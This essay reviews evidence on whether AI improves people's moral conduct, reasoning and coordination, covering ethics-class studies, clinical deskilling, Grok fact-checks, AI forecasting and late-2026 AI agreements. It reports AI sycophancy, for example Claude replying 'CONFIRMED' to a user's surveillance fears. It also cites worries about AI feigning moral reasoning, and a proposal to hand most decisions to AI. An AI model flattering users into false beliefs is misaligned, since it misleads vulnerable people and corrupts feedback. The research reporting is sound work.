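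### Why better reasoning might bring agreement

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, sets out the optimistic case before arguing against most of it. In that case, many moral disagreements are really about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. AI could correct both kinds of error. In experiments, AI has weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by giving them facts.

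AI might also be better than people at moral philosophy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom MacAskill and Moorhouse quote, suggests that philosophy has made slow progress because the human brain is badly suited to it. He compares the most celebrated philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs". If he is right, some moral questions may seem unanswerable only because nobody clever enough has tried. But in late 2026, models were still worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

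Optimists can also point to history. Over the past few centuries, much of the world has abolished slavery, adopted democracy and given women more rights. According to the World Values Survey, societies that industrialise tend to move away from traditional values and towards self-expression. Most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago. The philosopher Peter Singer offered an explanation in *The Expanding Circle* (1981): once people start to justify their conduct with reasons that apply to everyone, consistency pushes them to consider those they had left out.

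If this continued, people with different starting values would come to accept the same moral view and act on it, which is called moral convergence. Some who expect convergence think social creatures that reflect on how to live might arrive at similar answers, much as birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately. The comparison is imperfect because a society can hold a mistaken moral view for centuries and prosper, whereas a bird with a useless wing soon dies.

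### Was moral progress an accident?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and follow it closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could contain. This is a very high standard, and a world without poverty or cruelty might still fall far short of it. Their argument could therefore be right even if AI made people considerably kinder.

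They first argue that people today agree mainly about things useful for almost any purpose, such as health, wealth and freedom. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support hospitals. Their agreement could end once technology had made everyone healthy and rich. The first might then want to put people in constant bliss with hardly any desires left, which the second would consider a disaster.

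People also have practical reasons to agree with their neighbours. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the American government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but their views apparently changed more because of outside pressure than because of moral argument.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer three explanations of past progress that give little reason to expect more of it:

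- It was an accident. If Germany had won the Second World War, or if China had industrialised first, a different set of values might have spread.
- It came from economic conditions. Liberal societies may have prospered because industrial economies worked better with them. That advantage could disappear when human labour no longer has economic value.
- Global trade and the fear of war rewarded countries for conforming to each other's values.

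They add that people today were raised with modern values and so, unsurprisingly, see the path to those values as progress.

These explanations are hard to test, because history happened only once. More than one could be true, and moral argument could still have contributed. But if economic conditions caused most moral progress, AI could stop further progress by changing the economy, even while it improved people's reasoning.

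Past reforms also owed a great deal to people who protested, went on strike and built movements against their own mistreatment. Chickens cannot do this, and developers could design conscious AI systems never to complain. Reformers have sometimes succeeded on behalf of victims who cannot speak, as when the British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, but they usually find it harder. Many future moral questions may involve such victims.

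### Longer reflection could drive people apart

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people may have similar moral views now only because they have done so little moral reflection. They make roughly this comparison: if two people start at the same spot and each walk 10 metres in any direction, they end up at most 20 metres apart, but if they each walk 100 miles, they could end up 200 miles apart. AI would let people reflect far more. People could also choose advisers with different training, or even alter their own minds.

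Moral realists believe there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, and good arguments might lead everyone to them. If there are no such facts, it is less clear why people would come to agree on moral questions. Even two people who both wanted to create as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer should have them.

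The comparison with walking shows only that reflection could move people's moral views further apart. Mathematicians who think longer about a proof usually end up agreeing, because they can find each other's mistakes. Nobody knows how much ethics resembles mathematics in this respect.

### When people do not want the answer

Even if an AI system worked out the correct moral view and could explain it, people might still choose not to follow it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You may suspect that after years of reflection you would conclude that strangers have just as strong a claim on the money, but few people would cancel the present for that reason.

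Many people might not ask an adviser to question their values. Politicians, for example, usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may also fail to persuade them in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

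Optimists reply that AI could make people so rich that giving would require almost no sacrifice. Once they had everything they wanted for themselves, even a weak wish to do good would determine how they spent the rest. Today's billionaires offer only limited support for this. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of that income. Some plan to give much more when they die, but great wealth has not made most of them devote themselves to others.

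### Bargains between people who still disagree

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about a future in which people with different values make deals. Suppose a town has 100 households, and switching to eggs from uncaged hens would cost each household an extra €1 a week. Ninety households do not care about hens, but the other ten would each pay up to €12 a week to free all the hens that supply the town. If each of the ten pays €10 a week, they cover the extra cost for the whole town. This leaves the ten better off and the other ninety no worse off.

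Much larger deals might be possible in the distant future. Most of humanity could keep our own galaxy and run it by ordinary moral standards, while a minority with unusual values used the others. Each group might then get nearly everything it wanted. But such bargains have several conditions:

- The parties must be able to trust each other to keep the deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible.
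- People with good values must have something to bargain with. If a handful of people held all the power, there might be nobody with good values among them.
- The majority must not simply ban what the minority values most.
- The two sets of values must be compatible. People who value pleasure and people who value wisdom could build a society that had both, but two groups that each want everyone to worship their own god have little to trade.
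- Nobody must be able to profit from threats. In the example, a farmer who didn't care about hens could threaten to cage thousands more unless the ten households paid him.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about threats, because if people carried out even a small share of them, the harm could outweigh much of the good. They also doubt that a legal system could reliably prevent threats. Overall, MacAskill estimates that the future, if humanity survives, will achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its potential value, up from his earlier estimate of below 1 per cent.

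Bargains would help the hens without making the ninety households care about them. Bargains also depend on solving the commitment problem, and researchers have barely begun to test whether AI can help with that.

### Two replies

Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought, agrees that people probably would not believe or follow surprising moral advice from AI. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) concludes that AI should eventually make most of the important decisions itself. Before that, AI systems would have to show that they have no hidden motives, are good at philosophy, can change their values in response to arguments, and have made good decisions when less was at stake, such as in running a company.

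This proposal relies on AI being good in humans' place instead of making humans morally better. But humans would still have to decide which AI systems were wise enough to take over. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse himself says it is reasonable to worry that AI will imitate moral reasoning while telling people what they want to hear, because people disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like, so feedback on it isn't easy to get.

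MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the best future to a small island that humanity is trying to reach. A reader in the same thread would rather think of society as a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and would improve the ship without aiming for the island. Improving the ship seems a more useful standard for judging what AI might do in the next few decades. By that standard, convergence matters less than whether moral reasoning improves people's conduct at all, which researchers can study.

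### Ethics professors behave like other professors

If studying moral arguments made people behave better, professors of ethics should be among the best-behaved people at a university. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) surveyed 198 of them, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. The survey covered eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these, the researchers could also check what people had actually done.

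In an earlier draft titled *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) reported that ethicists had somewhat stricter moral opinions than other philosophers and other professors, but did not behave significantly better than both groups on any issue. The gap between opinion and conduct was clearest for meat. Sixty per cent of the ethicists said it was bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of other professors. But the three groups did not differ significantly in whether they said they had eaten meat at dinner the evening before.

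A survey of this size would usually detect a difference of about 15 percentage points between two groups but would often miss one of 7, so it can't rule out a small effect. But if conduct had followed opinion closely, the difference in meat-eating would have been far larger than 15 points. Related studies found that ethicists were no less likely than their colleagues to steal library books or litter, and that those in 1930s Germany were no less likely to join the Nazi party.

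These comparisons can't show how the same people would have behaved if they had never studied ethics. Schwitzgebel has suggested that ethicists take their standards of conduct from the people around them, even when their opinions change. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested that philosophy may have changed ethicists when they were students, before they became set in their ways, which would be a reason to study students.

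### What students bought after a class about meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested whether an ethics class changed the behavior of 1,332 philosophy students in California. Some students read a ten-page article against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and had the option of watching a short film. The others had a similar class on giving to charity. The researchers then examined receipts from campus restaurants. Singer and Cokelet had predicted that students would buy less meat after the class about it, while Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable effect.

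Schwitzgebel was wrong, and he, Cokelet and Singer repeated the study with new classes. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), they showed the film to only half of the students to measure its effect.

| Study | Thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical | Larger purchases that contained meat |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, meat class | 43% afterwards | 52% before, 45% after |
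| 2020, charity class | 29% afterwards | 52% before and after |
| 2023, class with film | 35% before, 51% after | 51% before, 37% after |
| 2023, class without film | 37% before, 56% after | 50% before, 47% after (not significant) |
| 2023, students not in the classes | Not asked | 52% before, 53% after |

Larger purchases are those of at least $4.99, which leaves out most drinks and snacks. Across all purchases in the 2023 study, the share with meat also fell in the class without the film, from 30 to 25 per cent, but the drop was barely statistically significant. The receipts came from only 113 of the students in the classes. The effect was about the same whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian.

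This is good evidence that an hour or so of moral argument can change what people do. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, but many students seem to have eaten a little less meat. The main weakness of the 2020 study is that when it gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, those who had taken the meat class were no more likely to spend them on a meal without meat. Too few students used the vouchers to rule out an effect of the size seen in the receipts.

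It is less clear that reasoning caused the change. In 2020, students' opinions about factory-farmed meat explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in how often they bought meat. In 2023, the film did not change opinions but may have further reduced purchases. Upsetting pictures or the example of classmates may have influenced purchases more than the argument did.

The results from the charity class are also discouraging. The students read an article by Singer arguing that people should give the money they spend on luxuries to the poor. Afterwards they were no more likely than the other students to call expensive luxuries unethical, and were slightly less inclined to avoid them. The argument may have annoyed them or made them realise how much they would have to give up.

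*Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) also found that people may not act on their good intentions. In three randomised experiments, a 20-minute documentary greatly changed what people intended to eat but did not change what they ate. Astronauts who say that space changed their values may likewise not have changed their behaviour.

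Evidence on how long such changes last is mixed. The 2020 meat-class study found no sign of fading over several weeks, and the pandemic prevented researchers from following students in the 2023 study for a year. Economists at another Californian college gave students a lesson of about 55 minutes on how meat affects the climate and health. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, meat purchases fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then returned to roughly their old level by the end of the year. But the economists' later analysis of more than 100,000 meals over three years found that the lesson had reduced meat-eating by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal. That comes close to lasting uplift in one kind of behaviour, though some of these students may have been thinking of their own health.

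### When AI gives the moral advice

An AI system could offer everyone something like the discussion in the meat class, but people may follow its moral advice whether or not the advice is good. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested this in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. They repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got arguments both for and against. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers and asked them to judge a similar dilemma. People tended to agree with the answer they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it, but 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgment without reading it.

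The advice could not have made participants' judgments more accurate overall, since it pushed some one way and some the other. Later models may give more consistent advice, but it can still be wrong. The experiment also used imaginary dilemmas, so participants gave up nothing by agreeing with the chatbot. People might resist more if it advised them to give away a month's pay.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly above that of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. This shows that the advice sounded good to them, but people also gave high ratings to the flattering advice that prolonged quarrels. The experiment on flattering advice is the closest evidence on moral conduct, and it suggests that an AI adviser's effect depends heavily on whether it is designed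 to please.

A direct test of whether AI can make people morally better would be to repeat the class on the ethics of eating meat with an AI system in place of the teaching assistant, and check students' meal receipts a year later. The test should also include a topic that would require a larger sacrifice from students than choosing a meal without meat.

### What factory farming suggests

Both optimists and sceptics can use factory farming as evidence. Optimists can treat it as a mistake that people have started to correct. Most philosophers who write about it agree that people in rich countries should eat less factory-farmed meat, and many students come to agree after one class. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite an estimate that if Americans ate just 3 per cent less meat, farmers would raise and kill 256 million fewer land animals a year.

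MacAskill and Moorhouse use factory farming as evidence against steady moral progress. It did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year. It grew while education spread and information became much easier to get. The animals could not organise against it, and many people who think it is wrong still buy the meat.

The sceptics have the better explanation of how factory farming grew, but the meat classes show that its customers can be persuaded, though the effects so far have been small. Price may matter more. If AI helped scientists make a substitute that was cheaper and tasted better than chicken, it could spare far more animals than ethics lessons would. People would then do less harm without having become morally better.

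## What AI in everyday and official use shows

Doctors, social media users and governments have now used AI long enough to leave records of its use outside the laboratory. Few of these records include a control group, so they are good evidence of how people use AI but weaker evidence of how it affects them.

### Doctors who had to work without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Many clinics now use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such AI, and looked only at the colonoscopies the doctors did without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per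 cent of 648 procedures in the three months after.

If the AI caused this, about six patients in every hundred went home with a growth that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed at the clinics. The study also cannot show whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks of practice. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI.

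A Norwegian trial has since studied the same question over a longer period. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

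| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI, but Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting improvement or loss in either group. In the last phase, the inexperienced group's average was still up by about half of the original gain, because the three doctors who had found the fewest growths at the start did only 56 colonoscopies between them in that phase. The remaining gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors.

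This does not quite refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall of about five points. The AI also didn't help them find more growths while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The trial didn't compare the inexperienced doctors with trainees who spent the same time practising without AI, which would have been the most useful comparison. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first, on average, and they might have improved more in that time without AI.

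Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists as evidence that AI gradually erodes expertise. The study, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), is detailed but doesn't prove this. It followed 42 staff at a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment. Planning became 15 per cent faster. After a few months, a planner who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two. A senior doctor said his "intuition is rusting" and that he less often immediately sensed that something was wrong with a plan. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven planners admitted they had become slower at working by hand.

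Most of this evidence is self-reported. Many of the staff had feared from the start that AI would sideline them, so they had reason to watch for signs of decline. A couple of planners took longer than they used to when the researchers asked them to make a plan without AI, but this was an informal workshop exercise. The quality of the plans stayed within acceptable limits throughout the early months.

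The doctor's remark about his intuition matters more than the slower handwork, because a human overseer is there to notice bad plans. Some staff tried to protect this ability. One made a plan without AI every week. Another organised a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's plan before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. The bet seems clever, since people who have committed to a prediction are more likely to notice when the AI departs from it, but nobody has tested whether it works.

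### When Claude agrees too readily

Anthropic has published the largest study of how an AI system might distort its users' beliefs and choices. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude might lead people to false beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. They also looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user returning to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written.

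| Risk to the user | Severe risk | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Handing over moral judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Handing over personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

(For personal decisions, the last column is slightly higher because it also includes conversations with only a moderate risk.)

In the severe cases of false belief, Claude tended to agree with what the user already suspected and seldom invented anything. For example, it replied "CONFIRMED" to someone who believed that relatives and intelligence agencies were watching them. Some users then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

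These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of leaving the user with false beliefs.

The exact rates are uncertain because it is hard to count rare events with an imperfect classifier. If Claude wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, these mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases of false belief. Human raters usually came within one level of Claude's rating, but on a four-level scale that check is too coarse to rule out such errors. The rates could also be too low, because the researchers saw only single conversations. People who follow bad advice may never come back to say so, and people who adopt a false belief usually don't know it is false.

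Users rated the risky conversations more favorably than average. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to have acted on Claude's moral judgments or used its scripts in ways they regretted. But people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations well. This agrees with the experiments on flattery, and it is the worst case for training on users' ratings, because the people most badly misled are also satisfied.

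Among conversations that users had rated, the share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic says it can't tell why, but Claude's users may have changed or begun to rate different conversations. Anthropic also reports that newer models flatter people less than older ones did.

The study counted only harm, so it can't show whether Claude makes people's beliefs better or worse overall. Claude must also have talked some users out of false beliefs that week, as AI did in the experiments on conspiracy theories, but nobody has published a count of those conversations. The study also didn't compare Claude with the people these users might otherwise have asked for advice, such as a loyal friend, who might also have agreed that an ex-partner was "toxic".

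### Asking Grok whether a post is true

On X, anyone can tag Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and ask whether a post is true. Grok usually replies in public within seconds. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity, a rival chatbot, between February and September 2025. This gives some support to Shulman's hope that people will consult an AI system about the facts when it's easy, though some users ask only to mock the person who wrote the post.

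Grok seems to be about as reliable as a human fact-checker on ordinary posts, but that is a low standard because fact-checkers often disagree with each other. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's verdicts matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64 per cent of the time. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite newer figures from the same team for 188 posts, where the two rates were almost equal (57.9 and 59.3 per cent respectively).

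Chatbots do worse on breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers about the fighting. The British fact-checkers Full Fact questioned several chatbots just before publishing their own verdicts, so the chatbots could not repeat them. Some mistook AI-generated political banners for real ones and placed footage in the wrong country. Both organisations looked at unusually hard cases, so their results do not show how often chatbots are wrong about everyday claims.

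Grok also tells people when a post they doubted is true, which other checkers rarely do. Wack and Warren studied 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51 per cent of the posts true. X's rules allow Community Notes to display only notes that call a post misleading, so X could show none of the 2,981 notes that volunteers wrote defending posts people had questioned. Confirming true posts matters for calibration, since someone who has learned to doubt everything online is no better calibrated than someone who believes it all.

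The 51 per cent figure is based on Grok's own verdicts, however, which could be wrong. Perplexity judged a sample of the same posts and agreed with 84 per cent of the "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of the "false" ones that it could assess. Only 30 per cent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so most people who asked had no easy way to check the answer.

These records show what people asked, but not whether they believed the reply. To test that, Renault and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when people knew the check came from Grok, their response depended on their party. This did not happen with Perplexity. People who ask Grok for checks are also much more likely to be Republicans, while those who ask Perplexity are more likely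 to be Democrats.

Shulman hopes each side will build its own model and be persuaded when the models' answers match. Something like this has begun on X without anyone planning it, but so far the answers often differ. The two chatbots gave the same rating to 53 per cent of the posts both had checked, and opposite ratings to 14 per cent.

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 of these exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found that Grok's replies typically reached only small audiences and that 77 per cent of users had asked Grok only once. The second finding probably exaggerates how casual the use was, because a regular user might appear only once in their sample of Grok's replies.

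### Has any community come to reason better?

If a profession, a forum, a town or some other community already reasoned better because of AI, that would be strong evidence for the hope that AI will make people wiser or better at coordinating. Convincing examples are hard to find. The most persuasive examples would come from people with no special interest in AI, such as geologists, because enthusiasts may adopt a tool whether or not it helps them.

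AI now writes some of the Community Notes on X. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that AI's share of the notes rated helpful rose from 11 per cent in December 2025 to about 18 per cent in early January 2026. A note needs support from both sides to earn that rating, so AI is already finding wording that opponents accept in ordinary public arguments, as the Habermas Machine did in experiments.

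But people may be losing interest in contributing to Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper in which Zhou and Hou projected how active the program would have been if Grok had not launched on X. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Renault and colleagues also found that the number of proposed notes fell substantially, but say their data don't show that Grok caused it. If it did, the decline would resemble the one in a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, in which good personal answers lead people to contribute less to shared knowledge. Grok's reply mostly helps the person who asked, while a note appears to everyone who sees the post.

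Apparently nobody has measured whether X's users hold more accurate beliefs than they would without AI, which would be necessary to show that AI improves reasoning on X as a whole.

Forecasting communities are a more promising source of evidence because their members track how accurate their predictions are. Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, has years of records from before and after good AI forecasters appeared. These records could show whether using AI has made its human members more accurate, but the published comparisons are between people and AI.

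### AI catches up with the best forecasters

In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that this was the first time an AI system had won it, and the news agency AFP reports that AI systems took the top two places.

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won over the summer by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. A statistical tie does not prove that the two teams are equally good, but the gap has clearly narrowed quickly. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville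 (2026) withdrew his claim of a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with a company that makes AI forecasters and has an interest in their success, but the contest results support him.

The best individual people still had a small lead in the summer comparison, where four of the ten professionals beat every AI system. The choice of AI forecasters for a team also mattered, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points. Someone who picks an AI forecaster without checking its record may therefore get much worse advice than they would expect from the headlines.

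### Better forecasts without known better decisions

No government or company is publicly known to have made better decisions because of AI forecasts. The closest examples come from traders. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), one founder says his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events. Another founder says their company was beating the stock market by 25 per cent.

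Alexander believes them. Turning $35 into $2 million means multiplying the stake about 57,000 times, and someone making fair bets would have at most one chance in 57,000 of doing that. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for any one person, but a more plausible one if a great many people tried and only the winner talked about it. The founders were also describing their own products.

Even if the profits are real, trading is the easiest case. A trader with a better forecast than the market can act on it alone and at once, and soon learns the result. A health minister deciding whether to ban exports of a medicine needs to know how likely a shortage is with and without the ban. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts first among the things that AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do. They are hard to score because nobody will see what would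 have happened if the minister had chosen differently.

AI has removed one obstacle to using forecasts. Alexander notes that a team of top human forecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer a question. But the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed mostly blamed the neglect of earlier forecasts on office politics and policymakers' lack of interest, which cheaper forecasts don't change.

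The lack of a known success is only weak evidence that none exists. AI matched the best forecasters just months ago, and large organisations take longer than that to change how they work. A company that profited from AI forecasts would also have good reason to keep quiet. It would be more worrying if there were still no known success in 2028.

### The agreements of late 2026

AI can lead people to cooperate in several ways. Its discoveries can create a problem that rivals have to solve together, fear of it can push governments and companies to agree on rules, and AI tools can help people reach a deal or keep one. Only the last of these would show that AI makes people better at coordinating. AI-written Community Notes and the AI analysis of public comments in Fort Collins are examples of such tools. Both help people find acceptable wording, but nobody has to keep a difficult promise afterwards.

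The clearest case of cooperation caused by an AI discovery came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete fiercely, issued a joint statement. They announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government first. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. Both will also switch to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

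The National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks on 2 December to speed up the same move. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

This was quick and sensible, but it was an easy case for cooperation. Both companies depend on secure communications, and either would have faced severe blame if criminals had used its methods. Neither had to trust the other about the danger, because each had found weaknesses itself. They had nothing to divide and little to gain by breaking the arrangement. There is also no sign that they used AI to reach the arrangement. AI created the danger, and people handled it much as security researchers have long handled serious flaws, by warning those responsible before telling the public. It will take years to see whether banks,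 hospitals and governments replace the weak cryptography in time.

Concern about AI itself lies behind two other agreements, and these are weaker.

| Agreement | Who joined | Who did not | What they promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026, with deadlines announced in December | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted the deadlines | Microsoft and all Chinese companies are missing from these six | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December |
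| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | The United States, China, Google and Meta | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |

The White House accord is voluntary, but it has deadlines that outsiders can check. Reuters reports that the companies must hire their auditors by the end of December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The auditors will start work before they know what standards to apply. Auditors should make it harder for companies to cheat unnoticed, but a company that leaves the accord risks little more than bad publicity and the government's displeasure.

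The Paris Call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, as The Next Web reports. The words "where appropriate" also let each company decide when to allow outside testing, so it would be hard to show that any company had broken the promise.

Both agreements show that fear of AI can lead competitors to negotiate, at least when their promises require them to give up little. Neither contains binding commitments between the United States and China. Those two governments have the most reason to worry about a sudden shift in power, and a promise between them would be the hardest to enforce.
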